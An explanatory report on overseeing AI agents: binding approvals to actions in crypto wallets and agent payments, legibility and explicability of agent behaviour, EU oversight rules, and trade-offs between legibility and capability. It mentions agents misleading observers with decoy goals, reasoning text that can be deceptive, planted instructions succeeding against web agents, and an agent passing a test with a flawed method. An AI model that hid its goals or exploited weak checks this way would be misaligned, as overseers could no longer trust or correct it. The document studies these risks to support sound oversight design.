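Here `keccak256` is a hash function for which it is practically impossible to find different data that give the same result. The owner calculates the digest on a second device and compares the two digests. If they match, both devices have the same data, but the owner may still not know what the data do. In the discussion of *ERC-8213*, its author writes that the proposal does not solve blind signing and is meant for technical users. Most people are unlikely to use it. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to check signatures on several devices.

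### What Clear Signing cannot prevent

Several kinds of failure remain possible:

- A contract may have no descriptor. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, counted 346 descriptors from 44 projects on 7 May 2026, a small fraction of the contracts in use.
- A descriptor may be misleading. Sourcify stresses that a place in the registry doesn't mean that a descriptor is safe, so protection depends on the reviewers and on which of them a wallet trusts.
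- A contract may change after the review. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8176* objects that an attestation covers a single point in time, while developers can upgrade some contracts later.
- A name may be false. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, warn of a worthless token that reports its own name as "USDT".
- Malicious software may control the screen. A wallet that runs on a compromised computer can display a false description, which is why a hardware wallet's separate screen matters.
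- The owner may approve an accurate description of a bad transaction, such as a payment to a swindler.

It is uncertain whether Clear Signing would have stopped the Bybit theft. Four Pillars argues that it could have, if the signers had read their hardware screens and those screens had stated that the transaction would replace the contract's logic. The signers had not fully checked those screens, and the attackers had no reason to publish an honest descriptor for their own code. ERC-7730 allows a wallet that finds no descriptor for a nested call to show only the call's hash. People who are used to approving unreadable data might have approved the hash too. If readable descriptions become normal, unreadable data will be a better warning.

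### What a shopper signs

European Union rules already tie approval to execution in a limited way for ordinary payments. The code that authenticates a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it must become invalid if either changes. If a museum raised its price from $60 to $64 after the buyer approved the payment, the code for $60 would not authorize the higher charge.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies a broader version of this idea to purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is continuing the work. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. It therefore requires software that contains no language model, called the trusted surface, to display the purchase and obtain the user's consent.

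If the museum supported AP2 and the user were present, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent assembles the order, and the museum returns a signed checkout, which records what it is selling and at what price.
2. The trusted surface displays the purchase, and the user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the order, and the payment mandate specifies the payee, the amount and the payment method.
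4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase.
5. The museum checks the checkout mandate against the current order, then starts the payment with the token.

Both mandates contain a hash of the signed checkout, by default:

`checkout_hash = SHA-256(signed checkout)`

The museum calculates this hash for its own checkout and compares it with the one in the mandate. If the museum has raised the total to $64 in a new checkout, the hashes differ and it must reject the mandate. The agent also cannot use an approval for the science museum's order to buy from the art museum, because the art museum's checkout has a different hash.

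The merchant cannot always verify that the user personally signed. In one version of the scheme, the trusted surface signs with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, so the merchant knows only that this company vouches for the user's approval. The same company may also run the trusted surface. If it does, both the user and the merchant depend on its software to describe the order accurately.

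The signed checkout can include refund terms, such as the line "30-day returns" in a sample from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. If the museum's checkout contained "No refunds", the hash would cover those words whether or not the user had noticed them. AP2 describes the mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user "saw" if there is a dispute, but like a record of a click on "Approve", they would not show what the user understood.

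### When the shopper is absent

An absent user cannot approve a final order, so they approve limits in advance. Open mandates record these limits and a public key that identifies the agent. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with the matching private key. The merchant then checks that the order is within the user's limits, and the companies handling the payment check the payment limits.

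AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The protocol can express the price limit and the number of tickets. But version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit on the order itself, the permitted merchants and the acceptable items, so "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of acceptable tickets, which may not exist before the sale opens.

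A user who wanted refundable museum tickets would have a similar problem. If the museum sold refundable tickets as a separate item, the mandate could name that item. Otherwise the developers would have to define a new kind of limit, which AP2 allows. Without that limit, an agent could buy nonrefundable tickets and still satisfy every signed condition.

The protocol has some safeguards against this. Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back what it expects to buy. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits can refuse to proceed until the user returns and confirms it. But the museum may not know that refunds matter to this user, and it could lose the sale by asking.

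### How far binding extends to ordinary clicks

Most clicks by a computer-use agent involve neither a blockchain nor a signed checkout. A harness can still bind an approval to part of what happens next, but less of it:

| Action | What the approval can cover | Who can refuse a mismatch | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum transaction | The exact data | The network | What the contract does with the data |
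| Purchase with AP2 | The signed checkout, or limits on it | The merchant and payment companies | Whether the merchant delivers what it promised |
| Ordinary click | The button, the form's values and the text on the page | The harness | What the server does with the request |

When it displays the approval request for the museum purchase, the harness could save the form's destination, the date, the number of tickets, the total and the refund terms. Just before the click, it would read them again and stop if any had changed. Jiang and colleagues' check for page changes is similar, but it doesn't link the page to a description that a user approved.

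The approval request would have to come from the same saved values. If the model wrote "2 tickets, $60" in its own words while the harness saved a form with a total of $64, the harness would submit the form as saved, but the description would be false. The harness should fill in details such as quantities and prices by fixed rules, as a wallet does with a descriptor.

The developer also has to decide which details the binding covers. If it covers the whole page, even a refreshed advertisement will cancel the approval. If it covers only the amount and the payee, as the European payment rule does, the museum could change the date or the refund terms without cancelling the approval.

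Once the request leaves the browser, the harness cannot control what happens. A click on "Confirm" might send only an order number, and the museum's server could look up a new price before charging the card. Neither the agent nor the user can inspect the server's code. An Ethereum transaction can also have unexpected effects, because a contract's stored values may change between preview and execution. But a token trade can include a condition such as "at least 0.25 WETH" (another token), and the contract can reject the trade if the owner would receive less. A website could also accept a maximum total, but the user would have to trust its server to respect the limit.

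If an agent writes a script that performs many actions, a harness can ensure that the script runs exactly as the user approved it, but the script may still click different buttons depending on the pages it encounters. So the harness would need to check each consequential action when the script reaches it, much as Anthropic recommends for batches of actions.

Many consequential clicks, such as deleting an email, are not purchases, so no merchant checks a mandate, and the email provider doesn't sign a statement of what "Delete" will do. The harness can still refuse to delete anything without a matching approval. In Summer Yue's inbox, this rule would have stayed in force even if compaction had removed her instruction to wait.

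## What legibility means and who asks for it

A harness that requires a matching approval controls one action at a time. It doesn't help an overseer tell from the agent's first few clicks what the agent is trying to do. An agent that opens a museum's ticket page may be about to buy tickets or may only be checking the price. Legibility is how easily an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. This meaning comes from robotics, but people who call for legible AI agents often mean something else.

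### Predictable movements and legible movements

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows which cup is the target can predict the arm's movement, and one who doesn't can try to infer the cup from the movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that the movement the first observer would expect can differ from the one that best helps the second infer the cup.

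The predictable movement is the likeliest one given the goal. It maximises:

`P(movement | goal)`

People expect others to act efficiently, so the predictable movement is usually the direct reach. But a direct reach looks much the same for either cup until the hand is nearly there. A legible movement curves away from the wrong cup, so that the observer can identify the right one early. It maximises:

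`legibility = ∫ P(goal | movement up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt`

Here `f(t)` is a weight that shrinks as the movement goes on, so early evidence of the goal counts for more. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

`P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)`

The last term is the observer's prior, meaning how likely they thought the goal was before the robot moved.

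Dragan and colleagues tested this by showing people videos of reaches towards one of two objects. To measure legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video once they felt sure of the target. To measure predictability, they told viewers the target and asked how well the reach matched what they had expected. The results supported the formulas' implication that one movement can be more legible than another but less predictable.

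In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a robot's movement could depart from the expected one. Exaggerated movements within that limit made the robot's intent significantly clearer to novices, but movements beyond it confused people and left them less confident about its intent.

### Two first clicks

An agent can often choose between pages to make its goal clearer, even though a mouse click has no path to adjust. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent intends either to compare prices or to buy tickets, and the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely.

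| First action | Probability if the agent means to compare | Probability if it means to buy | Observer's belief in "compare" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the ticket page | 0.70 | 0.98 | 42% |
| Opens a price list | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% |

With equal priors, the beliefs in the last column are:

`0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98) ≈ 0.42`

`0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 0.94`

An agent that intends to compare is more than twice as likely to open the ticket page as to take the other action, so opening the page is the more predictable action. It is also less legible, because an observer who sees it would slightly favour "buy" as the agent's goal.

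*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes a simpler score for single actions, calculated by dividing the action's probability under the agent's goal by its highest probability under any rival goal and taking the logarithm. A negative score means that the action is more typical of another goal. The price list has a ratio of 15 and a score of about 2.7, while the ticket page has a ratio of about 0.71 and a score of about −0.34.

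No first click makes an agent's intention to buy very legible. When the agent opens the ticket page, the observer's belief that it intends to buy rises only from 50% to 58%, so the agent would do better to state its intention.

The result also depends on the observer. If the user has just asked for tickets and is 90% sure that the agent will buy them, opening the price list raises the probability of "compare" to only about 63%. The probabilities in the table are the observer's estimates of how the agent behaves, so a user who has never seen an agent open a price list might not be able to infer its goal from that action.

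The formulas can also help an agent mislead. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the competing terms, describes planners that use a model of the observer to hide their goal or make a decoy goal look more likely. In the example, an agent that meant to buy could open the price list first, and the observer would be 94% sure that it was comparing. Legible behaviour is therefore good evidence of a goal only if the agent isn't trying to mislead.

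### Explicable plans and explanations

An overseer who knows the agent's goal may still find its behaviour puzzling. Explicability is how closely a plan fits what the observer expects of the agent, given a known goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over.

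To move a block, the Fetch robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk of toppling would expect it to skip tucking its arm. The robot's plan has four steps, the fewest possible in its model of the task. Three steps are enough in the person's model, so the robot seems to be wasting effort.

The Fetch robot could switch to the plan the person expects, but that might tip it over. The alternative is model reconciliation, in which the robot corrects the person's model until its own plan is also the best one in that model. Here, Fetch only needs to explain that driving requires a tucked arm.

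The person still doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso or that tucking the arm lowers it. Leaving out these facts keeps the explanation short, but if the person later learns only that the torso must be low, the robot's plan will look wrong again. Listing every difference between the person's model and the robot's would prevent this, but would make the explanation much longer.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to computer use. A shopping agent buys what looks like an overpriced item because it has information that the cheaper alternative is incompatible with the user's needs. Telling the user this would make the purchase understandable. But the agent has also failed to consider the user's budget, so its model needs correcting as well as the user's. Model reconciliation allows for this, since the person can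 respond to an explanation by disputing the robot's model.

That possibility matters because an explanation can be convincing and wrong. The method permits only corrections that agree with the robot's model, which may be mistaken. An agent using an outdated price could explain that it chose the science museum because it was the cheapest, and a user who believed this would have no reason to object.

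The method also needs an estimate of what the person believes. The 2017 work assumes that the robot already has the person's model in a usable form. Some later systems learn people's expectations from many volunteers, but the 2018 survey questions how well such averages fit an individual. An agent booking tickets for a new user has very little information about what that user believes.

### Five notions that can occur separately

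"Transparency" has at least two meanings. In research on planning, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats "transparent planning" as equivalent to legible planning. In discussions of AI policy, transparency more often means giving people access to information about a system, which is what it means here. Readable reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, is a separate concept. It is text in ordinary language that a model generates while working on a task.

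Each of these can occur without the others. In the cases below, the user sees only what the table mentions.

| Notion | What it requires | A case of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The agent's behaviour reveals its goal early | Told to buy tickets at one museum, the agent opens the price lists of three others. The user sees that it is comparing prices, but did not expect it to. |
| Explicability | The agent's behaviour fits the user's expectations | Asked to "sort out Saturday", the agent opens the ticket page. The user expected this, but cannot tell whether the agent will buy or only compare. |
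| Explanation | The agent corrects the user's model | The agent unexpectedly goes to a site the user has never heard of, then reports that the museum sells Saturday tickets only there. |
| Transparency | The user has access to the system's records | The user can download every page capture and click request, but cannot work out from the markup and element references what the agent was doing. |
| Readable reasoning text | The model's working is in ordinary language | Before a puzzling click, the agent displays "I'll look for the best option here." The sentence is clear but does not help. |

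The 2018 survey also separates explicability from predictability, which it defines as whether an observer can tell how the agent will finish. A robot with an arm sticking out may take a detour to avoid hitting a wall. Once it has set off, an observer can tell which way it will go, even though they would have expected the direct route. If two routes are equally good, either one fits the observer's expectations, but the observer can't tell which the robot will take.

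Which notion matters most may change with experience. The survey suggests that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. A regular user may stop being surprised that the agent always checks three price lists, but will still want to know whether it is about to buy.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

A company, a legislature and a research institute have each made a prominent demand for AI that people can oversee, but none of them asks for legibility as roboticists define it.

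OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) has a section called "Legibility of Agent Activity". OpenAI reasoned that users who know more about an agent's actions and internal reasoning can more easily notice when something has gone wrong. It suggested showing users the model's chain of thought and the inputs the agent receives from tools and other agents. It considered a ledger of the agent's actions particularly important.

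This is a looser use of "legibility" that covers transparency and readable reasoning text. An agent could be legible in this sense even if its clicks revealed nothing about its goal, as long as its records were open and its reasoning was in plain language.

OpenAI presented the ledger as a lighter measure than asking for approval, because it hardly slows the agent down. But OpenAI added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. By that standard, an agent could put museum tickets in a basket and just record it in the ledger, but it would need approval before making a nonrefundable purchase.

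OpenAI was also cautious about reasoning text. It cited early evidence that models sometimes do not rely on their chain of thought, so reading it could give users a false sense of security. The text could also grow too long to follow, and an agent asked to justify itself afterwards was likely to invent an explanation. OpenAI left open whether companies should have to show users this text, and whether all of an agent's reasoning should have to be in natural language, a requirement that might limit performance.

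Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, connect OpenAI's section with the problem of helping users verify what an agent does. They want users to have access to the agent's records and also to be able to check whether it has understood their goals and preferences. A record such as "Booked two tickets, Saturday" doesn't show whether the agent assumed the tickets had to be refundable.

### What European law will require

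The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal obligation, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
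- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The article doesn't use the word "legibility". Its requirements on understanding and interpretation call for transparency and probably some explanation. Monitoring for unexpected performance is related to explicability, because an overseer needs expectations to notice a departure from them. But the article doesn't require the system to behave as people expect or to produce readable reasoning text. It also requires the power to intervene, which none of the five notions includes.

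These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

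An agent that buys museum tickets would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require its approval request to mention refunds. An agent that ranked applicants on a recruitment website would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

### The critique from Data & Society

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, criticises oversight that depends on putting a person in the loop. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. In the products they have observed, companies mostly emphasise intervention and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation.

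Their evidence comes partly from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

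More disclosure would not necessarily have made such a mistake easier to find. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They therefore call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that the system should draw attention to the few signs that would reveal a failure while the user can still act.

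A researcher in the laboratory had such a sign for another task, classifying the leg movements of walking flies. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple plot of their positions shows whether the data still look like a walking fly's. The plot provides transparency, which helps the researcher check explicability by comparing the data with what he expects. But this check can miss an error when an agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently, because every label can shift by one frame while the plot still looks normal.

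Passi and Singh reject reasoning text as a substitute for reliable records because it can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They describe a chain of thought as an explanation the model produces after the fact, which blurs a distinction OpenAI had drawn between text generated before an action and a justification generated afterwards. Both can mislead, but only the earlier text can influence the action, so it is likely to be better evidence of how the model reached its decision.

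The laboratory cases show how agents can fail unnoticed, but not how often they do. They also come from experts who knew how the analysis should have been done, and few people shopping for tickets have a comparable method in mind. Passi and Singh propose moving much of the responsibility from users to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would choose which signs to show for a given task, and organisations would give overseers the time, training and authority to act on them.

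## Whether legibility requirements limit capability

An agent that has to act in ways people can follow may have to give up some of the best things it could do. OpenAI's 2023 concern about keeping all of an agent's reasoning in natural language was a version of this worry. The full argument has three premises:

1. The best available behaviour sometimes has no description that people can follow.
2. A legibility requirement rules such behaviour out.
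3. Removing options cannot raise the best achievable result, and may lower it.

Behaviour is "legible" here, in a looser sense than in robotics, if people can follow a description of it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of the first premise because programs have long played better than people. Some of what makes them better does seem to be unfamiliar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of the model's processing, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the later stages, which account for its superior play.

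This shows that the later stages do not represent familiar concepts in an easily readable form, but people might still be able to learn what those stages represent instead. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for patterns that seemed to stand for concepts, and found chess positions that illustrated each one.

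Four grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's own choices, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The table gives the share of positions in which each grandmaster found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% |
| B | 33% | 58% |
| C | 25% | 42% |
| D | 38% | 44% |

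All four grandmasters improved, although the evidence is thin. The percentages come from tests of only 12 or 16 positions, and grandmaster D found just one more move than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, and it describes one case in which the learning failed. The researchers had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts nobody could learn.

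Even so, the study is good evidence that people's lack of a description for something can be temporary, though developing one takes a lot of work. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack. The students were also some of the best chess players in the world. Someone using an agent to buy museum tickets will not study the agent's concepts first.

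An overseer has to understand an action and the facts that would change their decision about it, but they seldom need to understand how the agent chose it. Even if an agent buying tickets picks the 2 pm entry slot through a calculation that nobody can follow, the user can understand what they are agreeing to from the summary "Two tickets for 2 pm, $60, no refunds."

The harder cases are actions that look bad until the overseer understands the reason for them. A chess program may give up a rook to win fifteen moves later. The description "gives up the rook" is true and easy to follow, but most people overseeing the game would veto the move. An overseer could likewise veto an agent's decision to cancel a booking as the first step of a complicated plan to get a better one. The first premise is most plausible for long plans like these and least plausible for everyday purchases.

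### New words for shared concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes that if people and models have different concepts, they could coin words for the ones they need to discuss. It points out that people do this all the time. "Doomscroll" replaced a long explanation with one fairly precise word, while "vibe" is useful because it is vague. New words also combine with old ones, so a person who had learned a word for some habit of a model could ask for more or less of it, or for none in certain situations.

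*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to teach a language model a new word for a concept specified through training data, without changing the model itself. The model can then explain what the word means. The explanation might be wrong, but a developer can test it by replacing the word with the explanation and checking whether the model behaves the same way.

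A shared word would be especially useful in an approval request, which has room for only a few words. But the 2025 proposal distinguishes referring to a concept concisely from understanding it, and a new word directly provides only the first. An overseer who sees an unfamiliar word beside an "Approve" button may click anyway, just as Anthropic's testers approved commands they may not have understood. Someone still has to teach the concept, and the work with AlphaZero suggests that this can take a lot of effort.

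### Reporting an action or restricting it

A legibility requirement could let the agent choose any action, as long as it reports the action in terms people can follow. The second premise assumes instead that the requirement limits which actions the agent can choose. Research on arithmetic problems suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems. They used "legibility" in another loose sense, to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did noticeably worse on these than on solutions the model had written before training.

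The researchers then trained the model through a two-player game. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do. Over several rounds, the verifier becomes harder to fool.

The method also worked with people, although the prover had trained only against a small model. By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's, and the prover solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained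 only for correctness.

In that game, the prover had to work out an answer and persuade the verifier in the same piece of text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that is easier to check, and has to keep the same answer. They tested the result on 1,024 problems:

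| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Adding the translator barely reduced accuracy, whereas making one model do both jobs reduced it by more than half. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Kim and Lee used small models that are now old, and they note that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people could check the translations more easily, though the translations became shorter and better organised.

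If the result carries over to agents, a rule that requires only a report need not make an agent's decisions worse, but the report may not reveal much about those decisions. Kim and Lee's translator has to match the solver's answer but not its method, so a clear proof can accompany an answer that the solver reached in some other way. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a reader can check the proof itself. But a reader can't check "The tickets are refundable" from the sentence alone, so the harness has to compare it with the museum's page.

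A reporting rule can also deprive the agent of the same options as a ban, if the harness holds each action until an overseer accepts the report and the overseer rejects whatever they don't understand. The second premise is therefore true of approval requests with a cautious overseer, but largely false of a trace that the overseer reads later.

### When fewer options give better results

The third premise is true of the best available option, since the best option in a smaller set cannot beat the best option in a larger set that contains it. But the user's result depends on which option the agent picks and how well the agent carries it out.

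Take two options with invented values. One is worth 10 if the agent does it correctly, but nobody can follow it, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The other is worth 9, people can follow it, and it succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are worth nothing, the average results are:

`10 × 0.80 = 8.0`

`9 × 0.95 = 8.55`

The describable option is better on average if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time. Its advantage grows if failures do damage. If each failure subtracts 5, for instance because the tickets are nonrefundable, the describable option averages 8.3 and the other averages 7.0.

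A defender of the argument can correctly reply that an agent with accurate estimates would choose the describable option without being told to. The example therefore needs a reason why the agent would choose badly or why the rule would change the odds. For instance, the agent might be overconfident. If it believes the obscure option will succeed 90% of the time, it expects a result of 9.0, chooses that option, and gets 8.0.

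An overseer can also correct mistakes in an action they can follow, and cannot give the same help with one they can't. Suppose the agent does the describable option correctly only 85% of the time. In the final study of Magentic-UI, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the overseer corrected mistakes at that rate, the success rate would rise to about 93% and the average result to about 8.4, which is still above 8.0.

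Some restrictions remove options that would almost always be mistakes. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes how the payment company Stripe declares tools on its checkout pages. The tool that submits a payment appears only once the form is complete and valid. This prevents an agent from paying too early and seems unlikely to make any purchase worse.

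The web agent Baya provides a broader test. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built it to write a complete program before it contacts a website, using only operations from a list that they had prepared for that site. What the program finds on the site can determine which of its branches runs, but cannot add an operation. They compared Baya with agents that choose each step after looking at the page:

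| Agent | Tasks completed | Time per task | Planted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 seconds | 0% |
| Step by step, with a browser and the same operations | 66.7% | 87 seconds | 16.2% |
| Step by step, with a browser only | 55.1% | 60 seconds | 25.5% |

The agent in the middle row could use a browser as well as the listed operations, and it could change its plan at every step. It completed fewer tasks than Baya, and its flexibility also made it vulnerable to planted instructions.

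The restriction may not fully explain Baya's better results. Baya tests its program before running it and can revise it up to three times, while the other agents had to stop after 30 steps. Its program is also Python code, which most users could not read. But this is still a clear case of an agent with fewer options doing better in practice.

### Peak ability

The evidence that legibility requirements limit capability is strongest for agents' peak performance. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, gave a model a terminal and let it explore websites by writing its own code instead of choosing one click at a time. This simple setup achieved the best results so far on two benchmarks of web tasks. An agent that writes its own code can combine actions in ways that no list of approved operations would include.

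At the other extreme, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made a model write its entire plan before it received any screenshots. A separate model later looks at the screen and answers questions in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answers determine which branch of the plan runs. They tested this on 109 desktop tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in the usual way, by looking at the screen before each step. With the plan fixed in advance, the agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts.

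Foerster and colleagues also report that UI-TARS, a small open model, did up to 19% better with fixed plans than without. In that comparison, the model had three attempts at each task when it used fixed plans. On its first attempt with them, it completed 51 of 339 tasks, slightly fewer than the 60 it completed without them.

These losses come from planning without seeing the screen, a much harsher condition than having to describe one's actions. Such a strict rule can greatly reduce an agent's ability without making it easy to oversee. Users could inspect the plan before it ran, but few people could follow it, since the average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its parts were fallbacks that never ran.

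The three-premise argument is probably right that rules restricting what an agent may do limit its peak ability. A chess program that could play only moves its overseer understood would surely play worse. There is no comparable evidence that rules requiring only a report have this effect.

### Reliability

On everyday tasks, agents usually do better with actions that people can describe easily. In *CI4A*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 23 kinds of web component, such as menus and tables, a few simple operations for agents to use. To choose a date, for example, an agent can set the calendar's value to 31 December instead of opening it, finding the right month and clicking the day. On 182 web tasks, an agent with these operations succeeded 86.3% of the time and took 4.7 steps on average, compared with 70.3% and 10.4 steps for the best agent without them.

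"Set the date to 31 December" is also easier for a person to judge than a series of clicks, so in this case the same change helps both the agent and the overseer. But Qiu and colleagues' agent also received more information than its rivals. It could read every option in an unopened menu, which an overseer looking at the screen could not. Part of its success may come from this extra information, which would widen the gap between what the agent and the overseer see.

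*Tactile* reports a similar gain on Mac desktops, where its tools let an agent press a named button through the accessibility system. OpenAI's Codex completed 41.1% of tasks without the tools and 50.0% with them. The improvement was about ten percentage points where applications provided good accessibility data and about half that where they did not.

Agents with declared actions also had the highest success rate in WindTunnel, a benchmark from nekuda, which runs a directory of WebMCP sites and has an interest in the result. *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) compared ten methods on 49 tasks across eight websites. Agents that used WebMCP tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, while the methods that worked from screenshots or page structure succeeded in 84% to 94%. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* cautions that all eight test sites had well-designed tools.

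nekuda also divided the results by the length of the task. The table counts combinations of a task and a method, and treats a combination as solved if most attempts succeeded:

| Type of task | Solved with WebMCP | Solved with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question, 1–2 steps | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 |
| Short action, 3–5 steps | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Long action, 6–10 steps | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
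| Transaction, 8–15 steps | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

WebMCP had no advantage on transactions, the category that includes bookings and ticket orders. All five of its failures were on a single task, which every WebMCP method failed and at least one other method completed. The site's tools may have lacked an operation that the task needed, and an agent restricted to declared tools cannot work around such a gap.

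Better information seems to explain some of the WebMCP successes, as it may in Qiu and colleagues' study. When nekuda asked for a list of a studio's services, all three methods that used only screenshots failed on every attempt. Every method that received text or tools succeeded every time, including those that had to operate the page in the ordinary way.

Qiu and colleagues' agent and Tactile can both fall back on ordinary clicks when no better action is available, so those two comparisons show the effect of adding describable actions but not of removing the others. Baya comes closer to testing a restriction, and it also did well. The results make it unlikely that describable actions are less reliable on routine tasks, and fairly likely that they are more reliable where a site provides good ones.

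### Speed

Describable actions are usually faster, because one call can replace many rounds of looking and clicking. In nekuda's tests, WebMCP agents took a median of seven or eight seconds per task, while the other methods took 22 to 45. Stripe found a smaller gain on its own checkout. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* reports 60 successful test purchases, and the half made with WebMCP took 39% less time. Both companies had a stake in what they tested, but Stripe used a real checkout page, so its figure is probably a better guide to what a shopper would notice.

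Planning everything in advance can be slow. Baya took nearly four times as long as the step-by-step agent that had the same operations, which largely cancels any benefit for a user who is waiting. This delay can be avoided. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that also turns tasks into code, using tools that check their own conditions, and chooses among plans partly by how long each should take. The system ran 10.4 times as fast as Browser-Use, an open-source browser agent, and 2.4 times as fast as OpenAI's computer-use model, and was more accurate than both.

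Requiring an agent to use describable actions does not necessarily slow it down, but extra planning, extra checking and waiting for a person can.

### The overseer's time

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, so the agent can keep working while its user does something else. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), which gives an idea of how much waiting for approval reduces output.

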